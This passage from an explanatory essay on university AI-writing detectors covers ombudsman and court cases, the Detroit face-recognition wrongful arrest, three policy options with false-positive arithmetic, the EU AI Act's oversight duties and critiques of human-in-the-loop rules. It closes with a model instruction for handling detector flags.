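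Even false references can have an innocent explanation. In a case that the OIA helped to settle, a postgraduate said they had mixed up their references, and supplied the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The university gave no adequate reason for rejecting this explanation, and later offered to reconsider the case. Evidence can also settle a case without any dispute about software. The OIA rejected a complaint from a student who had told examiners that AI helped write the dissertation but had not declared this on the form provided.

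### Police face recognition

Police forces have had a similar rule for longer, and their experience shows that weak corroboration can easily satisfy it. When they use face recognition to search a database of photographs for an unknown suspect, many forces call a match an "investigative lead only", meaning that officers may follow it up but may not make an arrest because of it.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for stealing watches. Software had matched a blurry image from the shop's camera to an old driving licence photo of him. The match report carried a notice that the match was a lead and not grounds for arrest. Before the arrest, detectives showed a set of photographs that included his to a security contractor, who had watched the recording but had not witnessed the theft. She picked Williams. He was innocent, and he spent about 30 hours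 in custody.

The police had a software match and a witness who picked Williams from photographs, but her choice added almost no evidence to the match. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the recording, so a person comparing photographs with the same recording was likely to pick him too, whether or not he was the thief.

Under the June 2024 settlement of Williams's lawsuit, Detroit police may not arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition result, or on such a result followed by a photo line-up. They must also have independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime before holding such a line-up. The city agreed to train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and to audit the cases since 2017 in which police had used it to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement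 for four years.

Elsewhere, written policies have often made little difference. A 2025 Washington Post investigation, *Arrested by AI*, examined 23 police departments that had detailed records of their use of face recognition. It found that 15 had arrested people identified by the software without independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases contrary to their own policies. Most American forces don't publish such records, so these departments aren't a random sample and the result doesn't give a national rate. Officers can also conceal the role of the software. When a Louisiana detective sought a warrant in 2022 for Randal Reid, a Georgia man who said he had never been to Louisiana, he attributed the identification to a "credible source", a phrase that gives a judge no reason to ask about error rates.

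The Detroit rule suggests that universities should define further evidence more strictly. Formulaic phrasing in a flagged essay isn't independent of the flag, just as the security contractor's choice wasn't independent of the match. Notes, drafts and false references are independent of it, because the detector didn't examine the notes or drafts and doesn't check references. The file should also record that a detector was involved, even if the teacher later found better evidence.

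### What the student sees and who decides

The OIA advises universities to tell a student in writing which rule she may have broken and why they think so, and to give her all the relevant evidence, including the detector's report, before any meeting. The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* describes an autistic student whose university compared a flagged essay with some of the student's other work but did not share all of this evidence, so the student couldn't explain why the essays differed. The university also failed to weigh the student's plans and notes properly. The OIA upheld the student's complaint, and when the university reconsidered the case, it found no misconduct. The same detector had wrongly flagged the student once before, which suggests that it can repeatedly flag the same person's writing style by mistake.

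An American court ruled on similar grounds in January 2026. Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, submitted a history essay written with help from a tutor in a university support programme. Turnitin's detector scored it at 100%. His professor gave it a zero and reported him, and the university's academic integrity officer required him to attend a plagiarism workshop. Newby denied using AI and submitted results from two other detectors, which found no sign of it.

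The professor then wrote to Newby that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, but that its system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they contested the claim again. Newby appealed, and the same officer who had issued the finding rejected the appeal two days later.

Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, annulled the finding and ordered the university to remove it from Newby's record. The judge held that the professor's email undermined the accusation, that Newby should have had an adviser of his choice, that the officer had not considered the other detectors' results, and that an appeal to the person who made the decision was not meaningful.

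The ruling is narrow. It comes from a trial court, which could ask only whether a private university had acted arbitrarily or failed to follow its own rules. Marber did not decide whether Turnitin's detector was accurate or whether Newby had used AI. The results from the other two detectors may have been weak evidence, since a detector that misses a lot of AI text will often find nothing. But a university that treats one detector's flag as evidence can hardly refuse to consider negative results from others.

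Adelphi's appeal procedure was not unique. FOX 26 Houston's *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* describes a student whose first appeal went to the professor who had accused him. He lost that appeal and a second one to the department head, but a committee of four deans then reversed the finding because it doubted the evidence. In the United States, disability law may add requirements. Dorsey (2026), in *U. Mich. Student's AI Bias Claims Survive In Part*, reports that a federal judge has allowed a University of Michigan student to pursue discrimination claims over an accusation that she attributes to writing habits connected with her anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorders. The decision doesn't establish that she is right.

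### Three policies

Universities that have considered these problems disagree on what to do with detectors. Some have abandoned them, and others use them only to open an inquiry. A third option is to rely on the best detectors as long as they stay within a set error limit.

Mount Royal University's working group favours abandoning AI detectors and recommends in-class writing, drafts submitted in stages and oral defences instead. Curtin University's *Update on Turnitin AI detection tool* (2025) announced that the university would disable AI detection in 2026 but keep checking for copied text. The Straits Times' *Grappling with homework scams, US universities shun AI detectors* reports that a growing number of American universities, including Yale and Cornell, have banned or discouraged relying on detectors as the main evidence of cheating.

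The strongest case for this policy is that a university can change the work it sets so that there is less to detect. In September 2026, NESA, the authority that runs the Higher School Certificate in New South Wales, announced new rules that let schools set no more than one take-home task per course. The task can count for at most 15% of the school-based mark, or 7.5% of the final mark, so a student who cheats on it can't gain much. NESA also says in *Use of AI by students for the HSC* that schools should not make detectors their main safeguard and that, if they use detectors at all, a flag is only one input for a teacher's review.

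Changing the work also has drawbacks. Some of the instructors at Washington State said that their courses could not easily move to supervised assessment. Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026), advice from England's examinations regulator, notes that an assessment without internet access can no longer test the full range of research skills. Teachers also continue to suspect students after a detector is switched off. Six months after ACU switched off its detector, a student there complained online of being accused of using AI to invent someone's heart rate. A teacher who has never used a language model for writing may judge less accurately than the software did.

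The second policy keeps the detector but limits what a flag may lead to. Ofqual advises exam boards to treat detection tools as "sources of evidence rather than as sole determinants". The University of Melbourne keeps Turnitin's detector but, in *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool*, rejects the assumption that high scores automatically lead to allegations. This policy uses the information a good detector provides, but depends on staff having time to look for other evidence.

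Jabarian and Imas's audit of commercial detectors offers a starting point for the third policy. An institution first decides the highest false positive rate it can accept, then looks for a tool that stays below it. Attack of the Fanboy's *How accurate are AI detectors in academic misconduct cases* quotes a claim by Pangram, a detector maker, that its latest model wrongly flags 0.0041% of documents. At that rate, Washington State's 148,547 assessments would have produced about six false flags instead of 1,485. Pangram still advises teachers not to treat a high score as automatic proof.

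The table compares the second and third policies for 10,000 essays. AI wrote 1,000 of them, and the detector catches 90% of those. As in the earlier example, a conversation leads to a finding against half of the flagged students who used AI and one in ten of those who didn't. The lower false positive rate, 0.03%, is the upper limit from Desai and colleagues' test of Pangram.

| Policy | False positive rate | Correct findings | Innocent students investigated | Wrong findings |
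|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flag opens an inquiry | 1% | 450 | 90 | 9 |
| A flag opens an inquiry | 0.03% | 450 | about 3 | fewer than 1 |
| A flag is enough | 1% | 900 | 90 | 90 |
| A flag is enough | 0.03% | 900 | about 3 | about 3 |

If the lower rate is right, relying on the flag alone would produce twice as many correct findings as an inquiry and very few wrong ones. It would also produce fewer wrong findings than an inquiry based on the weaker detector. Someone who supports the rule against using a flag as sole evidence only because detectors are inaccurate should therefore be willing to drop it for a sufficiently accurate tool.

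It is hard for a university to know which row applies. If it believes that its detector's false-positive rate is 0.03% when the true rate is 1%, it wrongly punishes 90 students instead of three. To rule out a rate above 0.03% on its own students' writing, it would need about 10,000 supervised essays without a single flag. No ordinary university will collect that many, so it would have to rely on a figure from tests on other people's writing. If a flag leads only to an inquiry, the university will miss some correct findings but do much less harm if that figure is wrong.

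The rule is worth keeping even for an excellent detector, for two further reasons. The detector's few errors may fall repeatedly on the same students, as they apparently did on the OIA's autistic complainant. A student also can't answer a percentage the way she can answer a claim that her sources don't exist. For now, using flags to open an inquiry seems the best of the three policies if staff have time to inquire properly. If they don't, the university should not use the detector.

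### When to withdraw the tool

Guidance should state in advance what would make the university stop using a detector, because once complaints accumulate, too many people have a reason to defend it. According to the ABC, ACU knew of problems with its detector for more than a year before switching it off.

A university can suspend a detector when it fails an annual test. Suppose the university runs the detector on 300 new essays written under supervision each year and suspends it if it flags two or more. A detector with a true false positive rate of 1% would fail about 80% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would fail about 4% of the time. The test can't confirm the very low rates that makers advertise, but it would expose a tool that had become much worse. The university could also suspend the detector if the maker releases an untested update, or if planted cases show that reviewers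 no longer overturn false flags.

Universities sometimes withdraw detectors for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Arcadia University's *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026) explains that the university let its contract lapse because Turnitin had changed the terms. Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026) reports a dispute over how Turnitin uses students' essays; the company denies the accusation. Whenever a contract comes up for renewal, a university should check its terms and how the company uses students' work, early enough to warn staff of any change. Washington State's instructors lost their detector mid-semester when the subscription ended.

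If a university withdraws a detection tool because it concludes that the flags were unreliable, some of the students it has already punished may be innocent. Detroit's agreement to audit old warrants is a good precedent for reviewing those cases. The university could at least reopen every case in which the flag is the only evidence on file.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes parts of this guidance a legal duty for systems it calls high-risk. Article 13 requires the maker to supply instructions that state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and the measures used to test it, the circumstances that could make it less reliable and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people. Instructions that met these requirements would contain much of the statement of limits described earlier.

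Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The Act also names automation bias and says they should remain aware of it, which is a modest requirement given how often reviewers follow wrong flags. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

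The strictest oversight rule applies to remote biometric identification, which includes searching for wanted faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can exempt police, border and asylum authorities, whose mistakes can lead to someone being detained. For police searches of recorded images, another provision forbids decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. That provision might still have allowed Williams's arrest, since his case file also contained a line-up.

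It isn't clear that a detector for coursework counts as high-risk. The Act's list includes systems intended to detect prohibited behaviour by students "during tests", which covers exam surveillance but may not cover checking an essay written at home. A university that wants the protection of the requirements of Articles 13 and 14 should write them into its contract with the detector's maker.

The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that a law that took effect in July 2026 delayed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. For systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as education and policing, the duties now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices, they apply from August 2, 2028, instead of August 2027.

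### Does oversight excuse bad tools?

Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and public policy, has argued that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require some form of human oversight. He argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, since they can't reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong. In his view, the policies still make flawed algorithms seem acceptable, because an agency can answer any criticism of a tool by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of the agency and the tool's maker.

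The "investigative lead only" notice on Williams's file fits this description closely. It made it easier to defend face recognition as a tool that made no decisions, and it left the detectives responsible for resisting a match they had no good way to check.

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before an agency adopts an algorithm for a decision, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives should then review and approve the justification.

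Oversight has purposes besides catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes several roles that a person in an automated process can play, including giving reasons, taking responsibility and protecting the dignity of those affected. A student who explains her essay to a panel gets a hearing, which matters to her even if the panel is no better than the detector at recognising AI text. This is a reason to hold hearings, but it does not justify accepting a poor detector. A hearing also shows the student little respect if the panel always upholds the flag.

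Another reply is that some people can oversee some tools, as the results of Russell and colleagues' experienced readers suggest. Green's proposal allows for this, because it requires evidence that the particular oversight works, which the planted cases described in the previous section could provide. The practical objection seems stronger. If a university must prove that its review process works before it may use a detector, teachers will meanwhile rely on their own suspicions, which nobody has required them to prove reliable. Green's standard is fair only if the university also applies it to whatever it does without the tool.

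Green's proposal for public approval is harder to apply to a university, where the nearest equivalent is probably a vote in the academic senate, with students represented. The faculty at Washington State complained that nobody had consulted their senate about cancelling the detector. By Green's reasoning, a university should hold the vote before it buys a detector.

### A model instruction

The following instruction is for a university that uses a detector only to open inquiries. The time limits are illustrative.

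> Teachers may use the university's detector to choose essays for a closer look, but they may not set a mark based on a flag or upload students' work to any other detector. After a flag, the teacher may reread the essay and ask the student to talk about it and show notes or drafts. This is not an accusation, and we do not withhold marks or put anything on the student's record at this stage. A formal allegation requires evidence that doesn't depend on the detector, such as sources that do not exist. Typical AI phrasing, a second detector's flag and a lack of drafts are not enough. The integrity officer checks that this requirement is met before we write to the student. We send the student the rule in question, the passages concerned, the detector's report, its tested error rates and all other evidence. The student has ten working days to reply and may bring an adviser to any meeting. Two people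 who have not taught the student decide the case, and each records a view of the essay before seeing the detector's report. The university must show that misconduct is more likely than not. We answer every point the student has raised in a written decision, which we send within 30 working days of the allegation. Someone who had no part in the case hears any appeal, and if the student succeeds, we delete the allegation from the student's record. We suspend the detector if it flags two or more of the 300 supervised essays we test each year, or if its maker changes it and we have not yet repeated the test. If we withdraw it for unreliability, we reopen every finding that depended on it.
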